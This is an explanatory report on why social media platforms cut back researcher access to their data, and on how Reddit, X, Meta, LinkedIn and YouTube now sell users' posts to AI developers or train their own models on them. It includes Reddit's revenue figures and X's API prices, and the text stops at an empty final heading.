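# Why platforms resist sharing data with researchers: selling user data and training AI on it

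## What data do researchers want from platforms, and how did they lose it?

Researcher access to platform data means that a social media company lets outsiders, mostly academics but also some journalists and civil-society groups, collect and analyse what people post, how far it spreads and who sees it. Through much of the 2010s, the large platforms provided public posts cheaply or free. Facebook restricted access in 2018, and in 2023 and 2024 Twitter (now X), Reddit and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed, narrowed or started charging for the channels that researchers relied on most. In the same two years, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems started paying for the same kind of data.

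Researchers have not regained the access they lost. An independent British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to getting the data they need on subjects from children's wellbeing to misinformation and national security (Smart Data Research UK, *Final report*, 2026).

### What researchers study, and why they need so much of it

Much of this research concerns elections. *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who cannot tell who is active in a campaign, or whether a piece of campaign material is a deepfake. Born in Bradford, a health research programme in the north of England, can ask children how long they spend online each day, but Megan Wood of the Bradford Centre for Health Data Science points out that their answers don't show what they saw there.

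Scams are often paid ads, so people who study fraud want records of who bought each ad and whom it reached. NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis*, a 2026 report from a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, cites financial scams and false medical claims among its reasons for wanting searchable ad archives.

Children's safety has become the most politically pressing subject. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who outside the company will be able to tell whether such measures work. Answering that requires comparing what teenagers did before and after the measures took effect.

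Researchers need posts in bulk to answer any of these questions. For a 2018 study of how true and false news spread on Twitter, Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues had to follow each story through its chain of reposts. They used more than 4.5 million posts, and another 10 million for their modelling, according to NetLab UFRJ. Researchers also need bulk data to measure how common something is. A simple search can find fifty scam posts, but showing that scams make up one post in a thousand, or that they doubled after a rule change, requires a large sample of all posts. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that nobody could generalise about hate speech on Twitter from the 10,000 posts a month that its cheapest paid plan then allowed.

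### How researchers collect it

An application programming interface, or API, lets software request data from a platform in bulk. A researcher might use one to request every public post from March 2019 that mentions a measles vaccine, and receive the text, time, author and number of reposts of each. The company decides who may connect, which details to provide and how many posts each API user may retrieve in a month.

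Scraping collects data without using the company's channel. The researcher's program visits the pages that the platform shows to ordinary visitors and copies their contents, for instance by opening the profiles of 500 election candidates every night and saving whatever is new. This method is more independent than using the company's channel, but also riskier. Orben and colleagues call it a legal grey area that leaves researchers and their universities open to lawsuits from platforms, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* mentions ethical and institutional difficulties as well.

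The data are also either public or non-public. Public platform data are the posts, comments, counts and profiles that anyone, or any logged-in user, can see, such as a mayor's announcement and the number of likes under it. Non-public platform data are what only the company holds, such as a record of which teenagers saw a given video and which signals led the ranking system to pick it. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) classes individual usage behaviour and internal company documents as non-public.

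The closures of 2023 and 2024 took away researchers' access to public data. They never had regular access to non-public data, apart from a few partnerships that the companies ran on their own terms, such as Meta's project on the 2020 American election. Reopening every platform's old API would therefore restore only public data, and the Bradford researchers would still not know what the children in their study had been watching.

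Public data can also be less available than they seem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) points out that millions of people may be able to see a post on a platform that does not let researchers collect posts at scale.

### Open APIs, and the first restrictions

Twitter offered a free API from September 2006, as Nieman Lab recalled when the company ended it. From about 2010 most large platforms had something similar, and *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls the years that followed a golden age of access. Companies created APIs so that other businesses could build on their platforms, for example by automating video uploads to YouTube, and research was a by-product. The platforms got new services at little cost, and the outside developers got an audience.

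Access to platform data produced a large but uneven body of research, because researchers studied the platforms whose data they could get. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites a review of platform studies published in ten leading academic journals between 2017 and 2021. Nearly half used only Twitter data, although Twitter had far fewer users than Facebook or YouTube. Much of what scholars know about social media therefore comes from Twitter.

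Researchers' first serious setback in access to platform data came from a privacy scandal. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. The app, made by a Cambridge University academic, had collected information about its users and their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, Quartz reported in April 2018.

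Facebook responded the same month. In *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, Schroepfer (2018), the company's chief technology officer, set out nine changes. Until then, for example, users could let an app read the events they hosted or attended, including private ones, along with information about other people. According to AdExchanger's *Zuck Speaks*, developers would now need Facebook's approval to use the interfaces for events, groups and pages. Scholars of political mobilisation had been using those records. Deen Freelon, a communication researcher, concluded that Facebook had removed every method of systematic data collection that its terms of service allowed, and gave the name "post-API age" to the period that followed.

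The name was premature for the industry as a whole. Facebook still ran CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool it had bought in 2016, and in 2019 it invited academics to apply for it. Twitter expanded access in 2021 by opening a version of its API specifically for academic research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes wide API access in the mid-2010s followed by steady tightening. That summary fits Facebook, but Twitter's access was best for researchers just before it ended.

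### The closures of 2023 and 2024

Twitter's academic API gave approved researchers free access to the complete archive of public posts. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), an independent test of the tool, found that it returned almost all the posts matching a wide variety of search terms. Sheila Dang reported for Reuters in November 2023 that researchers could collect about 10 million posts a month. At that rate, a team could have gathered a dataset on the scale of the Vosoughi study's in two months.

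Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In early February 2023 the company gave researchers about a week's notice that free access would end on the 9th. CITAP's *Twitter API access fees threaten research*, from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, records the protest letter that followed. Twitter postponed the change several times, then introduced paid plans at $100 to $42,000 a month. The cheaper plans supplied less data than academics had been getting free. A former employee told Dang that the company made the decision because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover. That account comes from one anonymous source and does not involve AI.

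Pushshift, an independent archive that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, copied Reddit's posts and comments through the API as users published them, and let anyone search or download the full history. It was better for researchers than anything Reddit supplied, but it raised a privacy problem because it kept posts that users had since deleted. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023, citing breaches of its data terms, and later allowed it back only as a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators. Reddit still offers its own API under revised terms, but researchers told the Knight-Georgetown Institute's sources that the rate limits undermine their work.

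Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The tool had let academics, journalists and fact-checkers follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram for free, and newsrooms could use it without a programmer. Mimizuka and colleagues note that it covered only public pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. To use its successor, the Meta Content Library, researchers must get advance approval through Meta's process and work inside a closed virtual machine, and they cannot export the data. Size thresholds have persisted. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes one minimum follower count for including an account and a higher one for downloading its posts in full, so researchers cannot see small accounts.

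Access now varies by platform and region. In 2026 NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index* scored 15 platforms on how easily outsiders can get users' posts in Brazil, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It rated Facebook and Instagram "Negligible" in all three. X offers public posts, but at prices the index calls prohibitive. Only YouTube and Bluesky, a newer rival to X, had public APIs good enough for the top rating, which they received in all three places. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access, regardless of what other access they offer.

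### What the closures did to research

The best-known count of damaged research projects comes from a September 2023 survey about Twitter (now X). At Reuters' request, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group that defends the right to study technology's effects, surveyed 167 academic and civil-society researchers. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some without a reliable supply of fresh data. One of the stalled projects was a study of child safety on X.

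Most respondents who had cancelled or paused work blamed the API changes. But 104 of the 167 respondents also worried about legal action over their findings or their use of data. That July, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about the platform. One researcher moved a study of how people discuss rape to a different platform, citing both legal risk and doubts about the validity of data gathered without the API. The survey can't show how many projects would have continued if the company had raised its prices but not sued a critic.

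The survey also doesn't show what share of all Twitter research was disrupted. The Coalition emailed the questionnaire to its own members and to several academic mailing lists, so nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't reply. Researchers who had just lost a project had more reason to reply than others, and the Coalition itself had drafted the protest letter in February. The figures are best read as a minimum of about a hundred disrupted projects, out of an unknown total.

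A count of projects understates the loss, because some of it was in shared tools. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a conference talk, apparently on the same survey, and reports that many respondents had been building software packages, dashboards or public datasets that they could no longer sustain. Lukito gave the example of Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, which Musk had cited when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter.

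The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a unit of Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs, surveyed 477 researchers at Danish universities in August and September 2024 for *Access Denied* (2025). It based its results on the 222 who had worked with data from very large platforms or search engines. Of these, 51 percent had avoided a particular platform because they could not get its data, 33 percent had redesigned a project already under way, and 44 percent had avoided some research methods for fear of breaching a platform's terms of service. Among those who had avoided a platform, 65 percent named Facebook and 53 percent named X.

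This sample too may overrepresent people with complaints. The Danish ministry does not explain how it recruited the 477 or how many declined. The survey also asked about respondents' whole careers, so a scholar who gave up on Facebook in 2018 counts the same as one who gave up on X in 2023. The results could also understate the difficulty of getting data, because they leave out the 255 researchers who had never used platform data, some of whom may have stayed away because they expected a refusal.

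Unlike surveys, publication counts do not depend on who responds. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The annual number of studies grew by a median of 25 percent a year up to 2023, then fell by 13 percent after Twitter began to charge for data. The paper predicts a further decline, since much of the work published in 2024 probably used data collected before the shutdown. Twitter also changed its owner, name and moderation policies in the same period, which may have put some researchers off. The new charges may therefore not explain the whole drop, but the surveys suggest that lost access is the most likely main cause.

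### Why AI made the same posts valuable

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT learn to write from human writing. A developer runs a model over enormous quantities of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which words come next. Performance improves with the size of the model and the amount of text, a regularity that developers call a scaling law. Mimizuka and colleagues count this among the reasons why platforms grew cautious about giving data away. Social media posts are useful for training because much of their content appears nowhere else. For example, books rarely contain discussions in which several strangers argue about why a boiler keeps cutting out and the right answer is voted to the top. As NetLab UFRJ points out, AI companies can use access that platforms built for scholars to train commercial products.

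A model's training data doesn't cover anything that happened after its developer stopped collecting text. To answer a question about last night's match, an AI product therefore looks up current pages and passes relevant extracts to the model, which draws on them or cites them in its answer. This process is called retrieval, and it makes posts valuable for being recent. A developer can copy an old archive once and keep it, but a product that answers questions about current events needs continuous access to new posts, which a platform can meter, charge for by the month or cut off.

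Scott and Seiling say that platforms competing in AI have protected their advantage by limiting researchers' access to their data or making it prohibitively expensive. The timing partly supports this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Twitter announced the end of free access a little over two months later. But Twitter was also short of money then for other reasons, and Facebook had shut out most researchers in 2018, when hardly anyone was buying posts to train chatbots. YouTube, whose parent company Google is one of the leading AI developers, has one of the two most open APIs in NetLab UFRJ's index. It is therefore unclear how much of the closure the commercial value of the data explains.

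## How much do platforms earn by selling users' posts?

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, earned at most $140 million in 2025 from licensing what its users write, about 6 percent of its revenue. Advertising brought in the rest. Reddit is the best documented seller because its shares have traded publicly since March 2024, so it must publish accounts. For other platforms, outsiders can find price lists and the names of some customers but rarely the income, so any figure for the whole market is an estimate.

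### Reddit's contracts

Reddit's IPO filing in February 2024 disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total over terms of two to three years, or about $68 million to $101 million a year. *Reddit's reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer* (Robison, 2024) recounts news reports from the day of the filing that Google was paying $60 million a year for access to Reddit's API.

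A few months later Reddit signed a similar agreement with OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) gives an estimate of about $70 million a year, while Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts both deals at $60 million. The OpenAI price may also not reflect what an unconnected company would pay, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7 percent of Reddit when it filed to go public, according to Robison.

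Some buyers use posts for products other than chatbots. Reddit's *Q4 24 Shareholder Letter* announced a licence for Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, to make data products for the financial industry.

### What the buyers get

Reddit can sell a copy of its archive for training or a live feed for retrieval. Google's agreement includes real-time content, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, so it covers both.

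Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, gave a fuller list on the company's July 2026 earnings call: training, "post-training" (a later stage in which developers teach a model how to converse), "grounding" (another word for retrieval) and use as a search index (Reddit, 2026).

The live feed gives Reddit more bargaining power than the archive does, because a developer that let its contract lapse would lose access to whatever users wrote next. Reddit counted 26 billion posts and comments in July 2026, a billion more than a quarter earlier. AI products also rely heavily on this material. Columbia Journalism Review reports figures from the analytics firm Profound showing that, between August 2024 and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above its search results) and the AI search engine Perplexity both cited Reddit more than any other website. Reddit was the second most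 cited site in ChatGPT.

Besides paying Reddit for its posts, Google supplies it with AI tools and, more importantly, visitors. Reddit's readership rose from 132 million to 346 million between August 2023 and April 2024, after Google changed its search rankings in favour of forums. Nobody has shown that the licence caused the ranking change, which began before Reddit announced the deal. Still, Reddit gets so many of its readers from Google that it can't negotiate over the licence fee alone.

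### How much of Reddit's income this is

Reddit reports its licensing revenue as part of "other revenue", which also includes smaller items such as Reddit Premium, a paid subscription. The total is therefore an upper limit on what Reddit earns from licences.

The annual figures below come from Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note in its annual report for 2025. The 2026 figure is the sum of three quarterly amounts: $39 million from Quartz (2026), $43 million from Reddit's July call, and $48 million from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Quartz calls its $39 million "data licensing", but that almost exactly equals the quarter's total revenue minus advertising, so it must include all of Reddit's non-advertising revenue.

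| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804.0 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300.2 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,202.5 million | 6.4% |
| January to September 2026 | about $130 million | about $2,363 million | 5.5% |

The jump in 2024 reflects the first contracts taking effect. If Reddit's other revenue in this line stayed at its 2023 level of about $15 million, licensing brought in roughly $100 million in 2024 and $125 million in 2025. These estimates are fairly close to the press reports, which imply $120 million to $130 million a year from Google and OpenAI together.

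Licensing income has kept growing since, but advertising revenue has grown much faster. In 2025, "other" revenue rose by 22 percent and advertising revenue by 74 percent. The $877 million increase in advertising revenue was about six times total "other" revenue.

According to the same note in the accounts, customers on long-term contracts, mostly content licences, still owed Reddit $143.7 million for future access at the end of 2025. Reddit expected to record $118.9 million of that in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. Without renewals or new customers, most of its licensing income would disappear within about a year.

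### Why a small share still matters

Licensing costs Reddit very little. Its users write the posts for free, and it has to store and index them anyway to run the site. Supplying another customer mostly means running the API, negotiating the contract and enforcing its terms. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that data are "nonrival", meaning one buyer's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Most of the licences they describe are non-exclusive, so a platform can sell the same archive several times.

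Reddit doesn't publish a profit margin for licensing. In the second and third quarters of 2026, other revenue was about a twentieth of Reddit's total revenue but equal to about a sixth of its net income. A sixth is a rough upper limit on licensing's share of profit, because this estimate assumes that licences cost nothing to supply and ignores tax.

The money mattered more when Reddit was preparing to go public. Reddit lost $90.8 million in 2023, and a $60 million contract with almost no costs would have covered about two-thirds of a loss that size. Robison, a journalist, argues that Reddit restricted free access to its API in 2023 because it knew large technology companies would pay for it. This is an inference about the company's motives, but it fits the timing, since the paid contracts followed within about a year.

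Investors now watch these contracts closely. In September 2025, a Bloomberg report of early talks on new deals with Google and OpenAI brought Reddit's shares back to roughly level after they had fallen 5 percent that day, according to Sherwood News. In July 2026 the shares dropped 9 percent after the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting Google off. Based on the price Reddit had recently been paying to buy back its own stock, that drop erased roughly $3 billion in market value, about fifty times Google's annual fee. Investors can't have been worried about the fee alone. Many probably also feared that Reddit would lose visitors from Google's search engine, or saw the contract as a sign of how much Reddit might charge AI companies later.

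That expectation gives Reddit a reason to guard its data beyond protecting the revenue it already reports. If investors believe that posts will become more valuable, a free copy in circulation threatens future sales as well as current ones.

### The renewal talks of 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025 Reddit thought it had sold its users' posts too cheaply. "Every variable has changed since we signed those first deals," Huffman told investors that July, according to Sherwood News. Bloomberg reported in September that Reddit wanted its next contracts to include "dynamic pricing", under which it would earn more as its content became more important to AI answers. According to the report, Reddit also wanted Google to encourage Google's users to contribute to Reddit's forums, which would bring in new posts as well as readers.

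Google currently pays Reddit a fee that is reportedly flat, regardless of how often its AI answers draw on Reddit posts. A fee based on use would rise with each answer that drew on them, but the two companies would first have to agree on what counts as use. They could count citations fairly easily, though Google would hold the records. Nobody has a comparable way to count how often a model draws on something it learned in training. Usage pricing therefore suits posts retrieved for AI answers much better than it suits the archive of posts used for training.

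In the same month, Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites set payment terms for AI developers through a shared clearinghouse, much as songwriters collect royalties. No major AI company had committed to the standard when Columbia Journalism Review described it in October 2025.

The dispute then shifted from price to traffic. When Google uses a Reddit thread to answer a question itself, the person who asked has less reason to visit Reddit and see its ads. According to Quartz's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Reddit's leaders had discussed ending Google's access to Reddit's content for AI training. The contract was close to expiry, and the two companies were still discussing a renewal. The Journal's report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

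Three analysts raised licensing on the earnings call later that month, and one asked whether Huffman could imagine having no contracts with Google and OpenAI the following year. Huffman didn't rule it out, and said that "the range of outcomes is wide". He described training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as separate decisions, and said more companies had become interested in the data over the past year. A seller has good reason to talk like this during a negotiation, so the remarks are weak evidence of how likely the contracts are to end.

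The traffic problem has since worsened. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that search referrals fell by an average of more than one million a week in October. Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily users, about 130 million, could decline by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Huffman thought Google's AI features were the most likely cause, though Reddit hasn't measured how much they contributed.

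Reddit plans to test a version of its site that people can use only after logging in, starting in one or more countries outside the United States before the end of 2026. The company expects better ad targeting and more control over who gets its data. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, says Reddit also aims to keep AI from scraping the site. The test puts limited revenue at risk because logged-in and app users already generate more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its audience. A login wall would also block researchers who collect Reddit's pages without an account.

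No outcome of Reddit's talks with Google or OpenAI was public at the end of October 2026. One analyst on the July call expected the renewals to come due early in the first quarter of 2027. That timing is consistent with the drop in contracted income that Reddit's accounts show for that year.

### What X charges

X sells access to posts from a price list. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), a ruling against X under the Digital Services Act, records the plans as they stood in June 2024:

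| Plan | Price | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Free | nothing | uploading posts only, no downloads |
| Basic | $100 a month | 10,000 posts a month |
| Pro | $5,000 a month | 1 million posts a month |
| Enterprise | from $42,000 a month | larger volumes |

One note in the decision gives the Enterprise price as $42,000 per year. This must be an error, because the main text gives the price per month and even the smaller Pro plan cost $60,000 a year.

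A post cost one cent on Basic and half a cent on Pro, but a study can need millions of posts. Downloading the 4.5 million posts in the Vosoughi team's study of true and false news would take more than 37 years on Basic. An academic could once collect 10 million posts a month for free. Collecting that many on Pro would take ten months and cost $50,000. One researcher told the European Commission that Basic supported only "a skeleton of research" and that Pro was out of reach without a large grant.

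X charged companies and public-interest researchers the same prices for data. $42,000 a month may be an ordinary business cost for a company that resells the data to thousands of clients, but a university team has no clients to help pay it.

How much X earns depends on how many customers choose each plan and what the largest ones negotiate, so it can't be calculated from a price list alone. A hypothetical 100 Enterprise customers paying the minimum would bring in about $50 million a year.

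### Companies that resell social media data

Businesses were buying social media posts long before chatbots became popular. A shoe company wants to know whether people are complaining about its new trainers, and a bank wants an early warning when customers say its app has crashed. They subscribe to monitoring tools, which collect posts from several platforms and chart what people say about a brand.

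Brandon Silverman, who co-founded CrowdTangle and now campaigns for researcher access, and Chris Miles counted more than 250 commercial tools in this market. Basic packages start at around $500 a month, plans for large companies often exceed $2,000, and the most expensive cost $8,000 (Silverman, 2025, *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can't*).

The article's figures suggest a bigger market than the "$100 million-plus" one Silverman describes. Meltwater, one of the largest vendors, reported revenue of $439 million in 2022, and Brandwatch earns between $100 million and $200 million a year. These are total revenues, and some of the money may come from other services, such as tracking news coverage. They also measure what clients pay the vendors, not what the platforms receive.

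How much the platforms earn depends on where each tool gets its posts. Some vendors have partnerships with X, Meta or LinkedIn. Many others scrape posts or buy them from suppliers that do, and platforms earn nothing from scraped posts. Even the largest vendors acknowledged using outside suppliers where they had no official partnership. One sales representative said their company had found a way to get more Facebook data even after Facebook tightened its restrictions.

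Silverman and Miles learned much of this by posing as customers and interviewing 21 large vendors. That method can uncover practices that a company would leave out of an official statement, but sales staff may exaggerate their coverage to win a contract or misunderstand where their data come from. A sample of 21 larger vendors also can't represent all of the more than 250 vendors. The interviews are good evidence that scraping is common among vendors, but they don't establish what share of the market's data comes from scraping or how much vendors pay the platforms.

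Vendors can afford official access because they spread the cost over many customers. Brandwatch has more than 5,000 corporate clients. If it paid X's minimum Enterprise price, that would be about $100 per client per year, a small fraction of even the cheapest subscription. A researcher could in principle subscribe to a monitoring tool instead of paying X directly, but Silverman considers even these subscriptions too expensive for most academics and civil-society groups.

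### Other sellers, and platforms that do not sell

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 but did not publish a price. As on Reddit, volunteers wrote the material and other users voted on its quality.

News and book publishers are the best comparison on price because more of the terms of their deals are known. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith gets $16 million a year from OpenAI. Reddit's reported $60 million from Google is therefore high for a company that doesn't pay people to write its content.

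Publishers also share the money more often than platforms do. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the fee equally with the authors, and journalists at Le Monde receive a quarter of the paper's AI revenue. Reddit's users get nothing, which is the more common arrangement. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who made the material. Their list comes from announcements, company filings and press reports, and since most data sales stay private, the true proportion could be different.

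Meta and Google, which own the largest platforms, have no publicly known contracts to license posts from Facebook, Instagram or YouTube to outside AI developers. Meta does supply data to some monitoring tools, so it isn't opposed to all commercial access. Both companies build their own AI models, and a licence would give their competitors the same material.

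## What do platforms gain by keeping posts for their own AI?

A platform can profit from its users' posts without selling them. It can train its own AI models on them, let its assistant or search product look up new ones, and use them to decide which posts and ads to show each user. Blocking rivals' access to posts helps the platform most with lookup, because a rival's old copy won't include new posts.

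### Three uses, and how far each depends on exclusivity

To train a general model, the kind behind a chatbot, a platform filters spam and duplicates out of its archive and mixes the remaining posts with web pages, books and code. Exclusive posts give the model an advantage only if they contain something the rest of the mix lacks. Other sites probably have good advice on fixing a leaking tap, but they may not have slang that teenagers started using last month. A rival also needs to copy the archive only once to train on the same posts.

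Keeping posts exclusive also gives a platform an advantage in retrieval, where an AI assistant searches posts to answer a question. If an accident closes a bridge at eight in the morning and drivers post about it, an assistant that can search those posts can tell a commuter to avoid the bridge at ten past eight. A competitor without access has to wait for a news site to report the closure. The advantage ends once that report appears, but the platform gets a new one with every event.

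Ranking and advertising systems estimate how likely a user is to read, answer or skip each post, or to click on each ad, and show the most promising ones first. They learn largely from records of what users did before, which aren't public, so competitors don't have them. If a rival copied every public post on Instagram, Meta's advertising system would still work just as well.

Yet most of the money comes from advertising. Judging by Rijo's figures for the third quarter of 2026, if better AI raised Reddit's advertising revenue by a little under 6 percent, it would bring in as much as all the company's data licences. For a platform that depends on ads, the most profitable use of AI is therefore to improve advertising, which is also the use that benefits least from keeping others away from public posts.

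### X and Grok

X has gone furthest in combining a social network with an AI developer. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it released its first Grok model that November. Grok could draw on X's posts from the start. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so these deals moved X's data between his own businesses.

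SpaceX's shares started trading on 12 June 2026, as Engadget reported in *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). By October, SpaceX was calling its AI division Super Intelligence, and there was talk of a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Rogers's *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (2026).

SpaceX gives the most direct statement of what the group wants from X in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders. SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI business. It says that Grok has "proprietary access" to a live stream of about 350 million posts a day, and that this makes Grok's answers fresher and more relevant. This argument is mainly about retrieval, in which Grok looks up posts as it answers. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features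 in March 2026, out of 550 million monthly users of X and Grok together.

X's developer terms forbid customers of its API from using it, or the posts they get from it, to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" (X uses these terms for large general-purpose models but doesn't define them). Read literally, the ban also covers an academic who fine-tunes a freely available language model to recognise hate speech. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, dates the clause to 4 June 2025, about ten weeks after xAI bought X. She thinks X probably wanted to reserve its posts for its own models, but adds that it could also sell chosen partners the right to train on them.

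X has kept that second option open. KnowTechie's *X (Twitter) locks down data, no more free AI training from tweets* reports that when X introduced the clause, its outside collaborators could still train models on posts unless users had opted out. X also still sells data. SpaceX reports that X's revenue from data licensing rose by $88 million in 2025, so X must have earned at least that much from it. SpaceX doesn't break the increase down by type of customer, so it could have come from AI developers, companies that monitor brands, or both.

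The timing of the clause fits the idea that X was protecting Grok, but the timing of the earlier end to free API access fits much less well. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) matched AI launches at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta with restrictions on data access, and found that the two always came within six months of each other. For X, they pair the end of free API access with the arrival of Grok, but free access ended in early 2023, about nine months before Grok's first model came out.

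The other pairs are weak evidence too. One pair is Facebook's 2018 restrictions and its use of AI in content moderation, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal explains those restrictions much better. Large platforms also launch AI features so often that almost any policy change will fall within six months of one. Musk may have planned an AI company before he closed the free API, but the dates alone can't show that he did.

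### Meta in Europe

Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start using European users' posts in June 2024, but paused when Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait. In April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan to use adults' public posts and comments, along with what people typed to its assistant, Meta AI. It would exclude private messages between users and anything from under-18s' accounts.

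Meta gave users a form to object to the AI training instead of asking for their consent. It relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in EU privacy law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. On 21 May 2025 the Irish regulator said that Meta had improved its notices and made objecting easier. The regulator did not stop the training, but asked Meta for a report on the safeguards by October.

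Two days later the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an injunction. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and couldn't achieve the same result by less intrusive means. They also gave weight to the posts being public and findable through search engines. Because the application was urgent, the court made only a preliminary assessment. Meta began training on 27 May.

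The Cologne decision allows Meta to train on these posts partly because they are public. Meta still has an advantage over other developers because no one else can easily collect the posts in bulk.

Meta can also use its assistant to improve its advertising. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see. The change would start that December, initially excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. Someone who asks about hiking boots may then see ads for them. These conversations aren't public, so Meta would keep exclusive access to them even if it shared posts with researchers.

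### LinkedIn and YouTube

LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns, began training on members' data in the United States and some other countries in 2024. On 3 November 2025 it extended this to members in the EU, the UK and several other places. It uses profile details and public posts, but not private messages, to train models that generate text, such as a draft profile or a recruiter's message to a candidate. Training is on by default. Members can switch it off, but that doesn't undo earlier training.

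YouTube's terms give it a licence to use uploaded videos in its own business and that of its affiliates, which include Google. In June 2025 Google confirmed that it was using some YouTube videos to train its general model Gemini and its video generator Veo. People who upload videos can't opt out of this. Since December 2024 they have been able to choose whether other companies may train on their videos, and the default is no.

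A company can keep material for its own AI without closing its API, as YouTube does. YouTube's API is among the most open of any large platform's, but it supplies titles, comments and view counts, not the video files that a model like Veo learns from. X and Reddit can't separate research access from AI training data so easily, because researchers want to study the same text that AI developers want to train on.

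More platforms have claimed rights of this kind in recent years. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the companies that have been changing their terms of service, even though the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that it may treat such changes as deceptive.

### Reddit, which does both

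Reddit planned from the start to sell its posts and use them itself. In its 2024 filing to go public, it told investors it would license posts for AI training and use more AI in its advertising, 404 Media reported.

Since then Steve Huffman has put more emphasis on Reddit's own products. At a Deutsche Bank conference about a year after the March 2024 listing, he said that the company had started investing in search, in Reddit Answers and in training its own models following the deals with Google and OpenAI. He said there was "an incredible amount of value" in the posts and that Reddit was probably best placed to capture it, though it was still open to licensing. He is often credited with saying that the data are worth more inside the company than under licence. That comparison appears in the headline and summary of Molla's original report, *Reddit thinks it’s more valuable to use its data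 internally*, but not in the remarks she quotes.

Reddit Answers, which the company began testing in December 2024, answers questions with AI summaries of relevant discussions. In October 2025 Huffman told investors that Reddit was building it into the site's main search, which more than 75 million people were using each week (Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025)). That figure counts everyone who searched on Reddit, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the AI summaries.

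On the same call, Jennifer Wong, the chief operating officer, described a type of ad that includes a summary of favourable Reddit conversations about the product. People clicked 15 percent more often on such ads for Bethesda, a video game publisher. Reddit chose that example and gave no average for all advertisers, so the usual gain could be much smaller.

Every licence Reddit sells for retrieval helps to build a competitor to its own search. Google can answer a question from the same threads that Reddit Answers would use, and it reaches far more people. Reddit still sells these licences. More than two years after the first two deals, Huffman said the company remained open to new ones but was being "very deliberate and selective" about them, according to Search Engine Journal.

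### How selling differs from keeping

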